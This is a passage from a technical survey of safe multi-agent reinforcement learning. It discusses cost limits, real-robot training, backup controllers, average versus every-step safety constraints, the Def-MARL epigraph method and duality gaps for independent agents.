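Alatur and colleagues use coordinate ascent, which changes one agent's policy at a time:

1. The team starts with a joint policy that meets the limit.
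2. Each agent in turn looks for a better policy of its own while the others keep theirs fixed. During this search, too, the agents run only joint policies that meet the limit.
3. The team adopts the single change that improves the return most.
4. The agents repeat this until none of them finds a large enough improvement.

Only one agent learns at a time, so that agent faces a stationary environment and can use a safe single-agent algorithm. Every adopted change raises the shared return, which has a maximum, so the process has to stop. Alatur and colleagues prove that using one Lagrange multiplier for the whole team can lead to an unsafe joint policy when agents act independently, so they avoid this approach.

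The final joint policy is an approximate Nash equilibrium, in which no agent can gain more than $\varepsilon$ by changing its own policy within the limit. This equilibrium can still be poor, such as (B, B) in the climbing game.

With high probability, the number of steps that the agents need on the system is at most

$$\tilde O\left(\frac{n\,|\mathcal S|^2H^{10}\sum_i|\mathcal A_i|}{\varepsilon^5c^2}+\frac{n^2H^4}{\varepsilon^3}\right)$$

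Here $n$ is the number of agents, $|\mathcal S|$ the number of joint states, $H$ the length of a run, $|\mathcal A_i|$ the number of actions of agent $i$, and $c$ a safety margin. The symbol $\tilde O$ leaves out constants and logarithms. The bound adds the agents' actions instead of multiplying them, so 20 devices with five settings each contribute 100 rather than $5^{20}$. But the number of joint states usually still grows exponentially with the number of agents. Doubling the length of a run multiplies the first term by 1,024, and halving $\varepsilon$ multiplies it by 32.

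The bound is large for one of the paper's test problems, in which two agents cross a grid of 16 cells in six steps and may collide at most 0.1 times per run on average. The problem has 256 joint states and four actions per agent, and $c$ can be at most 0.1. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 per step and $\varepsilon=1$, the first term is about 6 quadrillion. Real learning may need far fewer steps, but the bound doesn't help an engineer estimate how long it would take.

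The guarantee also requires that the agents know the reward and cost functions and observe the full state, that there are finitely many states and actions, and that there is only one cost limit. The most demanding assumption is that, whatever permitted policies the others follow, each agent has a policy that brings the team's expected cost below the limit by at least the margin $c$.

A car at a junction can usually restore a safety margin on its own by waiting, but a solar inverter may not be able to. If its neighbours have pushed the voltage at a distant bus to the limit, the inverter may have too little influence there to lower it. The assumption that each agent can restore the margin alone is therefore least plausible in large networks, where each device controls only a small part of the system. Learning can also use up the margin. In both experiments by Alatur and colleagues, the constraint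 cost started at zero and ended close to the limit.

Those experiments used two agents on the grid and eight in a small congestion game. They confirmed that the agents can improve their policies while staying within the limit, but they did not test safe exploration of an unknown system, because the algorithm was given the transition probabilities in advance.

### More than 100 training runs on real robots

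*What Matters for Simulation-to-Online Reinforcement Learning on Real Robots* (As, Tirumala and colleagues, 2026) studies how to continue training on hardware. It reports more than 100 real training runs with a robot arm that lifts a cube, a four-legged robot that follows joystick commands and a remote-controlled race car that parks. Only one robot learned at a time.

All three policies did worse on the real robots than in the simulator. The arm found the cube but often failed to grasp it, and the car overshot its parking place. The four-legged robot had trained on a narrow range of commands so that it would have something left to learn.

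Ordinary training on the real robot could also make a policy worse. The critic learned in the simulator, so it overestimates the value of some actions on the real robot. The policy then chooses these actions more often and reaches states where the critic is even less accurate. As and colleagues analyse how much of the critic's error affects the next policy update. If each critic update leaves a fraction $q$ of the error, $M$ updates leave a fraction $q^M$. With $q=0.9$, 20 updates leave 12 per cent of the error.

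They therefore updated the policy only once for every 20 critic updates, and in smaller steps. All three robots improved with these changes, and none improved without them, even when the robots had first collected data with the unchanged policy. Reusing data from earlier real runs also sped up learning on all three. After roughly ten minutes of training, including resets, the arm grasped the cube almost every time.

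The results show that a safe starting policy gives little protection by itself, because ordinary training can quickly make it unsafe. The problem may be worse in a team, where every partner's update also changes the data the critic learns from.

The study did not test safe exploration. Its algorithm had no cost limit, and people reset the robots between runs and intervened when necessary to keep them safe.

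Vignola and colleagues tested a cost limit on hardware, with one race car that had to drive around a stack of tyres. The cost was the kinetic energy the car lost in collisions. The car started with a policy trained on recorded real drives. In three repetitions, it earned more reward than with that starting policy and stayed within the limit throughout. A version that checked only the average prediction had higher costs during training.

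This is direct evidence that pessimism can work outside a simulator, though on a small scale. The car used a set of neural networks instead of a Gaussian process, so the safety theorem does not apply. A person also had to return the car to its starting position after each run.

### A backup controller

A conventional controller can also protect a learning robot by taking over near danger. *Real-DRL* (Mao, Cai and Sha, 2025) combines a learning agent with a backup controller that is based on a physical model of the robot and serves only to keep the robot safe.

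Suppose a robot must not tilt by more than 10 degrees. The agent controls it until the tilt reaches 6 degrees, then the backup controller takes over and steers towards a smaller tilt, such as 3 degrees. The 4 degrees between the switch and the limit allow for delays in the sensors and motors. The agent regains control once the tilt is safely below 6 degrees.

The agent also learns from the backup's actions. Each training batch mixes the agent's own experience with recorded recoveries, and the share of recoveries grows as the robot gets closer to its limit. In a simple version of the tilt example, when the robot is at 6 degrees, 40% of the samples are recoveries, and at 8 degrees, 80% are.

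The backup controller calculates a new control rule each time it takes over, using the latest sensor readings. Mao and colleagues prove that the controller keeps the robot within its limits if the physical model's error stays below a known bound. They add a mechanism that monitors this error and compensates when it becomes too large.

The combination kept one real four-legged robot safe during learning indoors, even when people kicked it or dropped a weight of about 4 pounds on its back. A policy from an earlier method failed to keep the robot safe, both as a fixed policy and when it continued to learn on the robot, despite having trained in a simulator with randomised friction and delays. Mao and colleagues switched the backup off in the 20th run, after about 300 seconds of learning, and the agent kept the robot safe by itself.

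A separate experiment tested a learning agent combined with a backup that was already safe. On a simulated course of rough terrain with patches of ice, the robot took 55.5 seconds with the backup alone. With the learning agent, it took 45.3 seconds and used 19 per cent less energy. Four other methods ended in falls or collisions.

None of these tests involved a team. When one robot's backup controller takes over, its partners suddenly face different behaviour. If three robots are carrying a load and one backs away from an obstacle, the other two may drop the load. A team would need backup controllers that are safe together. Brorholt and colleagues solved this same problem for cars in a line by ordering their guarantees.

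### Three robots that learned from logs first

Anwar, Ravi and colleagues (2026), in *COHORT*, trained a team of three real robots, two wheeled and one legged, to share computing work rather than coordinate their movements. Each robot had to analyse camera images with large neural networks and could pass parts of that work to another. A bad decision could drain a battery or delay a result, but it did not steer a robot into a collision.

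Training had three phases:

1. **Imitation.** The robots first shared work through an auction, in which each estimated its cost of doing a task and the lowest bidder did it. A policy network learned to copy these decisions from the logs. More than 20 hours of recorded operation went into the training data.
2. **Learning from logs.** The network then learned to favour decisions that had turned out well. Each logged decision received a weight between 0.37 and 2.72, depending on how much better or worse the result was than a critic had predicted. This phase required no new trials.
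3. **Online learning.** The robots continued training with MAPPO while they worked. Lagrange multipliers raised the penalties for power use and missed deadlines when these exceeded their limits.

Learning from logs reduces exploration on the real system, but logs record only the outcomes of decisions the old policy made. If the auction never sent a certain task to the legged robot, the data cannot show how well that would have worked.

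The table gives the share of jobs that met both their speed and delay targets.

| Robot | Each robot works alone | Auction | Learned policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Husky (wheels) | 21.2% | 30.1% | 54.0% |
| Jackal (wheels) | 11.6% | 17.9% | 41.5% |
| Spot (legs) | 10.3% | 22.0% | 33.2% |

The learned policy did much better than the auction, but it still missed at least one target in 46 to 67 per cent of jobs. Anwar and colleagues say the policy strictly adheres to its energy and delay limits, which does not fit these figures. The battery results are also hard to interpret. Over 70 minutes, the Husky's charge fell by 20.5 percentage points with the learned policy and by 25 when it worked alone, yet its measured energy use was 22 per cent higher with the learned policy.

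The comparison does not show how much the robots gained from the online phase, because it leaves out the policy they had after learning from the logs. Average rewards rose during online training, which suggests that this phase helped, but the earlier phases may account for much of the advantage over the auction.

### Learning in place or retraining in simulation

The robot arm has shown the clearest benefit so far from learning on the real system, going from frequent failures to almost none within minutes. Gripping an object depends on contact forces and camera images, which simulators reproduce poorly. As and colleagues note that simulation alone often works very well for walking, where simulators are more accurate. The benefit therefore depends on the task. A fixed policy can also be good enough even when the simulator is imperfect, as the speed-limit signs near Nashville show.

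Engineers can also retrain the agents on real data collected by a fixed policy that doesn't explore. The case for online learning is stronger when conditions change too fast for this retraining to keep up, or when the agents have to try new actions to find out what has changed.

The safety record of learning on the real system comes from short runs on robots that people could reset. The race car's runs lasted 250 steps at 60 steps per second, or about four seconds. Nobody can return a motorway or a power network to its starting state after a bad run. Vignola and colleagues name learning without resets as an open problem and defer limits that must hold at every step to future work.

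None of these studies shows a team of agents learning safely at scale on real infrastructure. The hardware tests that had an explicit safety limit or a backup controller for movement each used one robot. The only hardware test with a team used three robots, which learned to divide computing work. No one has tested the theorem for teams on an unknown system, even in simulation. Pessimistic exploration is still a research proposal for a power network with dozens of inverters, but engineers can already train a policy in simulation and install it behind guards.

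## Is a limit on average harm enough?

The theorems for learning on a real system, like the one for MACPO, bound the average harm that agents do. *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Convergence to Generalized Nash Equilibrium* (Li and Azizan, 2024) objects that a single breach can be catastrophic, so a safety constraint must hold at every time step. *Solving Multi-Agent Safe Optimal Control with Distributed Epigraph Form MARL* (Zhang, So and colleagues, 2025) goes further and defines safety as zero violations. Defenders of average limits answer that a strict enough limit also makes disasters rare, and that requiring zero violations can leave agents unable to do anything useful.

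Both sides consider a collision worse than a scratch, but they disagree about whether an average over runs can reflect that difference and whether agents can learn under a limit strict enough to reflect it.

### Equal averages, unequal harm

Whether a limit on average harm is enough depends on the kind of harm. Suppose a team of warehouse robots is allowed to cause an average of €100 of damage per run. One joint policy causes €100 of wear in every run, while another causes no damage in 99 of every 100 runs and a €10,000 crash in the other. If the damage is only financial, the owner of a large fleet has little reason to prefer either policy, but if the crash can injure someone, the policies differ in an important way that the average doesn't show.

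Rare crashes are also hard to measure. In MACPO's tests on simulated robots, each update used a batch of 16 full runs. If one run in 100 crashed, 85 per cent of such batches would contain no crash, and the algorithm would measure a cost of zero. In the other batches, it would measure at least €625 per run, more than six times the limit.

An average is the right measure when harm adds up and less of it tomorrow makes up for more of it today. Examples include energy losses, battery wear, and wear on a switch that must be replaced after a certain number of operations. Small voltage deviations may also qualify if equipment tolerates them.

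A limit on average harm isn't enough for collisions, or for a voltage high enough to make protective devices disconnect equipment. Even a measure of harm that grows with the size of a breach may not distinguish one large deviation from many small ones. With an upper limit of 1.05, fifteen steps at 1.06 and one step at 1.20 have the same total excess, 0.15.

### Why a limit of zero is hard to learn

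One remedy is to set the limit on expected cost to zero. For a policy that has finished training, this is the same as requiring the constraint to hold at every step. Let $g(s)$ be the amount by which state $s$ exceeds a physical limit, so it is positive during a breach and zero or negative otherwise. The cost of each step is then $\max(0,g(s))$.

A limit of zero makes learning difficult. No cost can be below zero, so the Lagrange multiplier can rise but never fall. Suppose random exploration still causes an average cost of 0.2 per run. With a step size of 0.1, the multiplier rises by 0.02 per round, or by 20 over 1,000 rounds. The effect of each breach on the policy grows in proportion to the multiplier, which makes the updates larger and less stable. If the team then becomes perfectly safe, the multiplier stays where it is, even if it is far higher than needed.

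Zhang and colleagues tested this with MAPPO-Lagrangian. Because its published settings barely change the multiplier, they raised the multiplier's learning rate to 0.003, the lowest rate at which the constraint had an effect, and training became unstable. They also tried replacing the total cost with the worst value of $g$ in a run. This value is negative when the whole run is safe, so the multiplier can fall. In the one task they tested, the multiplier still kept rising. The policy was unsafe at the lowest of three learning rates, and training was unstable at the other two. Guo and colleagues also list unstable training and sensitivity to settings among the weaknesses of Lagrangian methods.

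Learning with "zero constraint violation" can still include runs that do harm. *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the phrase for learning in which every policy keeps its expected cost within a limit. That limit can apply to a single time step, but it is still a limit on an average. For example, if a crash has a cost of 1 and nothing else has a cost, a policy with a 1 per cent chance of crashing has an expected cost of 0.01 and satisfies a limit of 0.01.

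### The epigraph form

Zhang and colleagues' algorithm, Def-MARL, removes the multiplier. It treats the task as something to minimise, such as the distance between drones and their goals. This task cost, $L(\pi)$, is the negative of the return and is separate from the cost of harm. Let $G(\pi)$ be the largest value of $g$ that any agent reaches at any time in a run. The problem is then

$$\min_{\pi} L(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad G(\pi)\le 0$$

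The epigraph of a function is the set of points on or above its graph. Def-MARL uses this idea by adding a number $z$ that must be at least as large as the task cost:

$$\min_{\pi,z}\; z\quad\text{subject to}\quad G(\pi)\le 0,\quad L(\pi)\le z$$

This has the same solution, because the smallest permitted $z$ equals the lowest task cost of any safe policy. The two conditions hold together exactly when the larger of $G(\pi)$ and $L(\pi)-z$ is no more than zero. The problem therefore splits into two parts. For a given $z$, the inner problem is to find the policy that minimises

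$$\max\{G(\pi),\;L(\pi)-z\}$$

The outer problem is to find the smallest $z$ for which this minimum is zero or less. The table shows how this works for three possible joint policies of a drone team. The last three columns give each policy's score in the inner problem, where lower is better.

| Joint policy | Task cost | Worst value of $g$ | $z=4$ | $z=6$ | $z=15$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 4 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
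| Careful | 6 | −0.05 | 2 | 0 | −0.05 |
| Very slow | 12 | −0.50 | 8 | 6 | −0.50 |

With $z=4$, the direct policy has the best score, but that score is positive because the policy breaks the limit. With $z=6$, the careful policy has the best score, zero, and it solves the original problem. A larger $z$ favors more cautious policies, and at $z=15$ the very slow policy has the best score. Since the algorithm subtracts $z$ instead of multiplying by it, a large $z$ does not make the updates larger.

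Def-MARL solves the two parts at different times:

1. During centralised training, it draws random values of $z$ and trains all the agents' policies to solve the inner problem for each value. The policies receive $z$ as an input. After each step, the algorithm subtracts the task cost of that step from $z$, much like money spent from a budget.
2. It also trains a network for each agent that predicts the worst future value of $g$ from the agent's local observations.
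3. During operation, each agent searches for the smallest $z$ at which its network predicts no breach.
4. In theory, agents that can communicate then adopt the largest of their values, so that the agent in the most danger decides how cautious they all are.

In most tests, the researchers left out the last step, and it made little difference with three agents.

In *Safe Continuous-time Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Epigraph Form*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue that this design's random values of $z$ add noise to training and that its search at every step can be too slow for real-time control. Their version calculates $z$ during training and produces policies that don't need it as an input.

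### Simulated results

Zhang and colleagues tested Def-MARL on eight simulated tasks, six with moving particles and two in which several agents control the joints of a running robot. They compared it with fixed penalties and with MAPPO-Lagrangian. With small penalty weights or multipliers, the agents did the tasks well but often broke the safety constraints. With large ones, they were safe but did the tasks badly. In a task where three agents had to pass through a corridor and cover three goals, the team left one agent behind when the weights were small and ignored the goals when they were large. Def-MARL covered all three goals. Across the eight tasks, it was about as safe as the most cautious alternatives and performed much better than they did.

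The finished policies still broke the limits sometimes. In the six particle tasks with three agents, between 97.9 and 99.0 per cent of agents stayed safe for a whole run. At 97.9 per cent, between 2 and 6 per cent of runs contained a breach, depending on how often several agents were unsafe in the same run. Zhang and colleagues also ran policies trained with eight agents on 512 agents, and 99.5 per cent of the agents stayed safe, which means that two or three were unsafe in an average run. A safety rate per agent is itself an average, so, like average harm, it does not show how breaches are spread across runs.

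Safety also depended on a margin that the engineers choose. In one task, 93.4 per cent of agents stayed safe without the margin. The largest margin kept all of them safe but raised the task cost by about a quarter. The range of $z$ also has to suit the task. For the running robots, the researchers found it by first training agents with no safety constraint.

All these figures describe finished policies, not exploration. Def-MARL's training deliberately includes unsafe behaviour, because it draws some values of $z$ that are too low for any safe policy. For these values, as with $z=4$ in the table, the agents learn a policy that breaks the limit. This is harmless in a simulator, but real drones would crash.

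### Tests on real drones

Zhang and colleagues then ran the trained policies on Crazyflies, small four-rotor drones. They compared the policies with model predictive control (MPC), which uses a model of the drones to plan a short sequence of commands, carries out the first one and plans again. They tested a centralised version, in which one controller planned for the whole team, and a decentralised version, in which each drone planned for itself as if the others would keep their current velocity.

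In the corridor task, three drones had to pass through a narrow gap and cover three goals. In the inspection task, two drones had to stay outside a zone around a third drone while keeping it in sight as it flew a figure of eight. Each controller started from 16 different positions.

| Controller | Corridor: successful runs | Inspection: safe runs | Inspection: average steps with target out of sight |
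|---|---|---|---|
| Def-MARL | 100% | 100% | 85.5 |
| Centralised MPC | 0% | 100% | 206 |
| Centralised MPC, goals assigned | 87.5% | – | – |
| Decentralised MPC | 62.5% (goals assigned) | 43.75% | 251 |

The Def-MARL drones learned to go through the corridor one at a time, and they also succeeded in all nine corridor runs with seven drones. In the inspection task, they waited on opposite sides of an obstacle and took turns watching the target. Centralised MPC got stuck in poor plans, such as sending only the nearest drone, and improved greatly when the researchers assigned each drone a goal. Decentralised MPC had unsafe runs because drones wrongly predicted how the others would move. A run was unsafe if drones entered each other's safety radius, which was larger than the drones themselves.

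These are good results for learned coordination on hardware, although 16 successes out of 16 are compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 17 per cent. They provide little evidence for choosing between average and every-step limits, which were compared only in simulation. No policy trained with an average limit flew, and centralised MPC was as safe as Def-MARL in the inspection task.

### States that are already lost

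Keeping to a limit at every step also means avoiding states like that of the car that is too close to an obstacle to stop. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (2026) defines a state as feasible if at least one policy, not necessarily the current one, keeps the limit at every later step. With $g$ as before, this means

$$V^*(s)=\min_{\pi}\max_{t\ge0}g(s_t)\le0,\qquad s_0=s$$

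For a team, feasibility depends on what the agents do together. Suppose two vehicles approach each other head-on at 5 metres per second, and each needs 12.5 metres to stop. When they are 30 metres apart, they can avoid a collision if both brake, but not if only one does. At 20 metres apart, braking can no longer prevent a collision.

Li and Azizan argue that algorithms should not pursue reward in infeasible states, where a breach is coming whatever the agents do. Their method gives each agent two policies. The safety policy ignores reward and tries only to keep the worst future value of $g$ as low as possible. The task policy pursues reward where this is safe. The states from which a joint safety policy can respect the limits forever form its controlled invariant set. Each round of the method works as follows:

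1. Calculate the worst future value of $g$ under the current safety policies, for every state.
2. Improve the safety policies one agent at a time, each taking the others' latest policies into account.
3. Find the new controlled invariant set.
4. Outside it, let the task policies copy the safety policies.
5. Inside it, let each agent in turn choose the action with the highest expected return, but only from actions after which the safety policies could still keep the system safe.

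Li and Azizan prove that the set never shrinks and that each agent always has a permitted action inside it. But the method may not find all the feasible states. Suppose two robots carry a plank towards a kerb. If neither lifts, the plank scrapes the kerb. If only one lifts, the plank slides off, which is worse. If both lift, it clears the kerb. When neither is lifting, neither robot can make things safer by changing only its own action, so the method can settle on scraping the kerb and classify the state as infeasible. The climbing game has the same structure, with reward in place of safety. Li and Azizan accept this limitation to avoid searching through all joint actions, and call the result the maximal *identifiable* set.

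### What a generalised Nash equilibrium means here

When agents share a safety limit, the actions open to one agent depend on what the others do. In a generalised Nash equilibrium, no agent can raise the team's return by changing only its own policy without pushing the team over the limit. Li and Azizan prove that their method converges to such an equilibrium.

Suppose two vehicle chargers share a cable that can carry 10 kilowatts. The team earns 3 points per kilowatt at the first charger and 1 point per kilowatt at the second. If the first draws 2 kilowatts and the second draws 8, the team earns 14 points. This is a generalised Nash equilibrium, because the first can't draw more without overloading the cable and the second would lower the reward by drawing less. The team could earn 30 points if both changed together, with the first drawing all 10 kilowatts and the second none. When learning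 converges, the joint policy therefore respects the limit but may earn much less than the team could.

The proof also assumes that the algorithm can calculate the exact consequences of every joint action in every state. The practical version, multi-agent dual actor-critic (MADAC), replaces these calculations with neural networks and enforces the limit with a Lagrange multiplier. A small error in these networks can make an infeasible state look safe. The formula discounts future values of $g$, so the safety value of every feasible state is exactly zero. With a discount factor of 0.99, a breach of size 1 that lies 500 steps ahead changes this value by less than 0.01.

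Li and Azizan tested MADAC on six simulated tasks in which two to four agents controlled one robot. It earned much more reward than MACPO and MAPPO-Lagrangian, with equal or fewer breaches by the end of training. Some of the extra reward probably came from the underlying learning algorithm, because in the tasks with a four-legged robot, MADAC also earned more than HAPPO, which had no safety constraint but used an older type of update. Early in training on the HalfCheetah robot, MADAC broke the speed limit heavily and had more breaches than MACPO, so the method with an every-step limit was less safe during that period than one with an average limit.

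### The case for average limits

Algorithms with average limits can still provide some information about lost states. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that a prediction of total future cost can also identify feasible states. If costs are never negative, a predicted total of zero means that the current policy will not break the limit from that state. The paper also adapts multipliers to limits that must hold in each state, so engineers can use a multiplier without relying on an average over runs.

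Defenders can also limit the probability of a disaster directly. A chance constraint requires that

$$\Pr\nolimits_{\pi}\big[g(s_t)>0\ \text{for some } t\big]\le\xi$$

An undiscounted limit of $\xi$ on the expected number of unsafe steps guarantees this, as Wachi and colleagues show, but it can be much stricter than necessary. If a typical breach lasts 50 steps, a limit of 0.01 unsafe steps allows a breach in only one in 5,000 runs, not one in 100. Engineers can avoid this by assigning a cost of 1 to the first unsafe step of a run and 0 to every other step. The expected cost then equals the probability of a breach, and any algorithm for average limits can use it if its critics' input includes whether a breach has already occurred.

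Another option is to limit average harm over the worst runs only. Li and Azizan cite work by Chow and colleagues (2017) on such constraints. For the warehouse robots, the average damage in the worst 1 per cent of runs is €100 under the first policy and €10,000 under the second, so this measure distinguishes the two policies.

These replies answer the objection that averages cannot express rare disasters, but small risks are difficult to measure. A team that runs once a day with a 1 per cent chance of a crash per run has a 97 per cent chance of at least one crash in a year. Reducing the yearly risk to 1 per cent requires a risk per run of about 0.003 per cent. Confirming that with 95 per cent confidence takes about 110,000 runs without a crash, which is possible in a fast simulator but would take about 300 years at one run a day.

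Limits that apply at every step also have drawbacks. Wachi and colleagues note that stricter constraints usually lower the reward. In a system with random disturbances, there may be no policy that satisfies every-step limits with certainty. If a strong enough gust can always push two drones together, every state in which they fly is infeasible by the strict definition, and engineers have to decide what probability of collision to accept.

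Policies can also be hard to train under average limits, even when an average is the right measure. *Scalable Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via State Augmentation and Consensus* (2026) reports that only seven of 414 policies, each trained with a different fixed pair of multipliers, met the constraints. The paper instead lets the policy respond to changing multipliers. This method applies only to agents whose actions do not affect each other's states, which excludes most of the shared systems where joint actions are dangerous.

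Engineers can combine a limit on the average with a strict limit. *Lagrangian or Lyapunov?* (2026) trains agents in a communication network using multipliers, which control energy use only on average, and adds an action mask during operation. The mask tracks how much energy each transmitter has left and switches the transmitter off when the next step would use more than remains. If a transmitter has 10 units of energy and each active step uses 3, it can be active for three steps, and the mask blocks a fourth. The energy limit then holds in every run, whatever policy the agents have learned. The mask is simple because it only has to count the energy a transmitter has already used, whereas a guard against collisions would have to predict where every robot will move next.

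## Can a safety limit be divided among the agents?

Many limits on expected cost apply to a team as a whole, but each agent chooses only its own actions, so the agents need a way to divide the limit. The simplest is to give each agent a fixed share. The two vehicle chargers on a 10-kilowatt cable earn 3 points and 1 point per kilowatt. Shares of 5 kilowatts each protect the cable but earn 20 points, while giving all the power to the first charger would earn 30. To set better shares, engineers have to know in advance which charger earns the most per kilowatt.

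A penalty on each unit of the limited quantity can determine how the agents divide it during learning. If the penalty is 2 points per kilowatt, the first charger still gains 1 point per kilowatt and draws all 10, while the second would lose 1 point per kilowatt and draws none. A Lagrange multiplier is a penalty rate of this kind. Methods that use multipliers assume that some rate leads the agents to the best safe joint policy. Such a rate exists for a single controller under mild conditions, but it may not exist for agents that randomise independently.

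### Why a price works for one controller

In one case of the earlier delivery robot example, no penalty per collision makes the careful policy the best. The careful policy returns 65 with 1 collision per run, which is the limit. The fast policy returns 100 with 5 collisions, and the very slow policy returns 60 with none. A single controller that commands all the robots can do better than the careful policy by using the fast policy in one run out of five and the very slow policy in the others. It then averages 1 collision per run and a return of $0.2\times100+0.8\times60=68$.

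The right penalty is 8 points per collision. At that penalty, the fast and very slow policies both score 60, and the careful one scores 57. Each further collision allowed per run would raise the team's best return by the same 8 points.

In general, strong duality means that

$$\max_{\pi}\min_{\lambda\ge0}\big[J(\pi)-\lambda(J_c(\pi)-d)\big]=\min_{\lambda\ge0}\max_{\pi}\big[J(\pi)-\lambda(J_c(\pi)-d)\big]$$

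The left side is the best return within the limit, because the Lagrange multiplier can grow without bound, which rules out any policy that exceeds the limit. On the right side, the multiplier is set first, and the controller then chooses the policy that scores highest under it. In the example, both sides equal 68. The duality gap is the right side minus the left side.

Paternain, Chamon and colleagues proved in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (2019) that the duality gap is zero for a single controller if rewards and costs are bounded and some policy stays strictly within every limit. Their proof depends on the fact that, for any mixture of two policies, there is a single policy that takes each action in each state exactly as often as the mixture does.

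However, the right penalty does not guarantee the right mixture. At 8 points per collision, the controller could also drive fast in every run and have 5 collisions. *Cooperative Multi-Agent Constrained POMDPs* (Khan and Subramanian, 2023) likewise warns that a policy with the best score at the optimal penalty may still break the limits. In practice, the penalty keeps moving above and below 8, the controller alternates between the two policies, and its average behavior over many rounds approaches the right mixture.

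### Two valves that must match

Separate agents cannot always carry out such a mixture. Suppose two agents each control a valve that is open or closed at every step. The team receives a reward of 1 when the valves are in the same position and 0 otherwise. Valve 1 must be open at least half the time, and valve 2 must be closed at least half the time.

If both agents can see the same coin toss at each step, they can open both valves on heads and close both on tails. The valves always match, so the team earns 1 per step and meets both limits exactly.

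Now suppose the agents randomise independently. Valve 1 is open with probability $p\ge\tfrac12$ and valve 2 with probability $q\le\tfrac12$. The expected reward is

$$pq+(1-p)(1-q)=\tfrac12+2\big(p-\tfrac12\big)\big(q-\tfrac12\big)$$

The first bracket is never negative and the second is never positive, so the reward is at most ½.

Lagrange multipliers cannot lead the agents to this best safe reward. Let $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ be the multipliers on the two limits. The Lagrangian is $1+(\lambda_1-\lambda_2)/2$ with both valves open and $1-(\lambda_1-\lambda_2)/2$ with both closed. At least one of these is always 1 or more, so the maximum of the Lagrangian is never below 1, and it equals 1 when both multipliers are zero. The best safe reward is $\tfrac12$, so the duality gap is $1-\tfrac12=\tfrac12$.

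The table shows what happens when an algorithm adjusts the prices with a step size of 0.1 and the agents always learn the joint policy with the best score.

| Round | $\lambda_1$ | $\lambda_2$ | Learned policy | Limit broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | Both open | Valve 2 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.05 | Both closed | Valve 1 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0 | Both open | Valve 2 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.05 | Both closed | Valve 1 |

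The switching never stops, even with a smaller step size. Every policy breaks a limit, and if engineers stop training and install the latest one, it will keep breaking that limit. A graph of averages would not show this, because averaged over the rounds, the valves meet both limits and earn a reward of 1. Fixing both penalty weights above 1 doesn't help either, because valve 1 then stays open and valve 2 stays closed, which is safe but earns no reward.

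### What independence costs

Chen, Huang and Zhou (2024) showed in *On the Duality Gap of Constrained Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that the problem is general. Alatur and colleagues had found the same kind of duality gap in constrained Markov potential games.

Chen and colleagues describe a joint policy by how often it takes each joint action in each state. Call this frequency $\nu(s,\mathbf a)$, with later steps discounted as usual. For a single controller, the possible frequencies satisfy only linear conditions, and any average of two possible sets is possible too. Finding the best safe policy is then a linear program, which computers can solve efficiently. Independent agents must satisfy a further condition for every agent $i$:

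$$\nu(s,\mathbf a)\,\nu(s)=\nu(s,a_i)\,\nu(s,\mathbf a_{-i})$$

Here $\nu(s)$ is how often the system is in state $s$, and the two factors on the right are how often agent $i$ takes its action there and how often the others take theirs. The equation requires the agents to choose their actions independently in each state, and it is quadratic because it multiplies frequencies. If two valves follow a shared coin flip, they are open together half the time, so the left side is ½. Each valve is also open half the time, so the right side is $\tfrac12\times\tfrac12=\tfrac14$. This policy is the average of "always open" and "always closed", and it violates the condition even though both of those satisfy it.

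No efficient algorithm is known in general for problems that combine safety limits with agents that act independently. The difficulty comes from the combination, since either condition is manageable alone. Without safety limits, a team that sees the full state has an optimal deterministic policy, which separate agents can carry out. In the model of Chen and colleagues, every agent sees the full state, so local observations do not cause the difficulty.

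The duality gap equals the return that the team loses because its agents cannot randomise together. Once the Lagrange multipliers are fixed, the problem has no separate safety limits and the best policy needs no randomness, so independent agents can score as well as a central controller. The dual problem therefore has the same optimal value for both, and for a central controller that value is the best safe return.

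This loss can be large even when the limits are mild. In an example from Chen and colleagues, two agents each choose 0 or 1 and earn 1 when they match. With a discount factor of ½, the highest possible return is 2. The safety thresholds require the discounted frequency of both choosing 0 to be at least ⅛, one sixteenth of its highest possible value, and likewise for both choosing 1. Agents that share a signal can meet both thresholds and still earn 2. The best independent agents choose 0 with probability ¼ each, or ¾ each, and earn only 5/4, a gap of ¾.

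### A bound on breaches that is too optimistic

Chen and colleagues also analysed how the gap affects an algorithm that adjusts prices. If $V_k$ is the total of safety score $k$, $\xi_k$ its threshold, and $\lambda_{\max}$ the highest price the algorithm may charge, their theorem states that after $T$ rounds

$$\sum_k\lambda_{\max}\,\mathbb E\big[\max(0,\xi_k-V_k)\big]\le\frac{C}{\sqrt T}+2\Delta$$

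The average is over the policies from all rounds, $C$ does not depend on $T$, and $\Delta$ is the duality gap. More training shrinks the first term on the right but not the second, so the algorithm may settle on policies that breach the limits. Earlier analyses had shown only that such algorithms for teams converge to a stationary point.

The true breaches can be larger than the theorem allows, even in the paper's own example. Agents that choose 0 and 1 equally often exceed both thresholds by ⅜, so the theorem's formula gives a maximum Lagrange multiplier of about 14.7. But the algorithm switches forever between "both 0" and "both 1", and each of these misses one threshold by ⅛. The left side of the theorem's inequality is therefore always about $14.7/8\approx1.8$, which is more than $2\Delta=1.5$.

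The error is in a late step of the proof, which chooses new comparison prices in each round, although an earlier step needs the same prices in every round. Once this is corrected, the proof bounds only the shortfall of the average over all rounds. In the example, this shortfall is zero even though no single policy is safe, as with the valves.

### Learning without prices

Chen and colleagues propose an algorithm that avoids the duality gap by using no prices. In each round, the agents check their safety scores in random order. If they find one that is too low, they update their policies to raise it. Otherwise they raise the reward. Each agent applies

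$$\pi_i^{\text{new}}(a_i\mid s)\propto\pi_i(a_i\mid s)\,\exp\big(\alpha\,Q_i(s,a_i)\big)$$

where $Q_i(s,a_i)$ is the expected total of the chosen quantity if agent $i$ takes action $a_i$ and the others follow their current policies.

These updates treat the agents' contributions as if they could be added up. The error in doing so is the advantage gap,

$$\zeta=\max\Big|A(s,\mathbf a)-\sum_iA_i(s,a_i)\Big|$$

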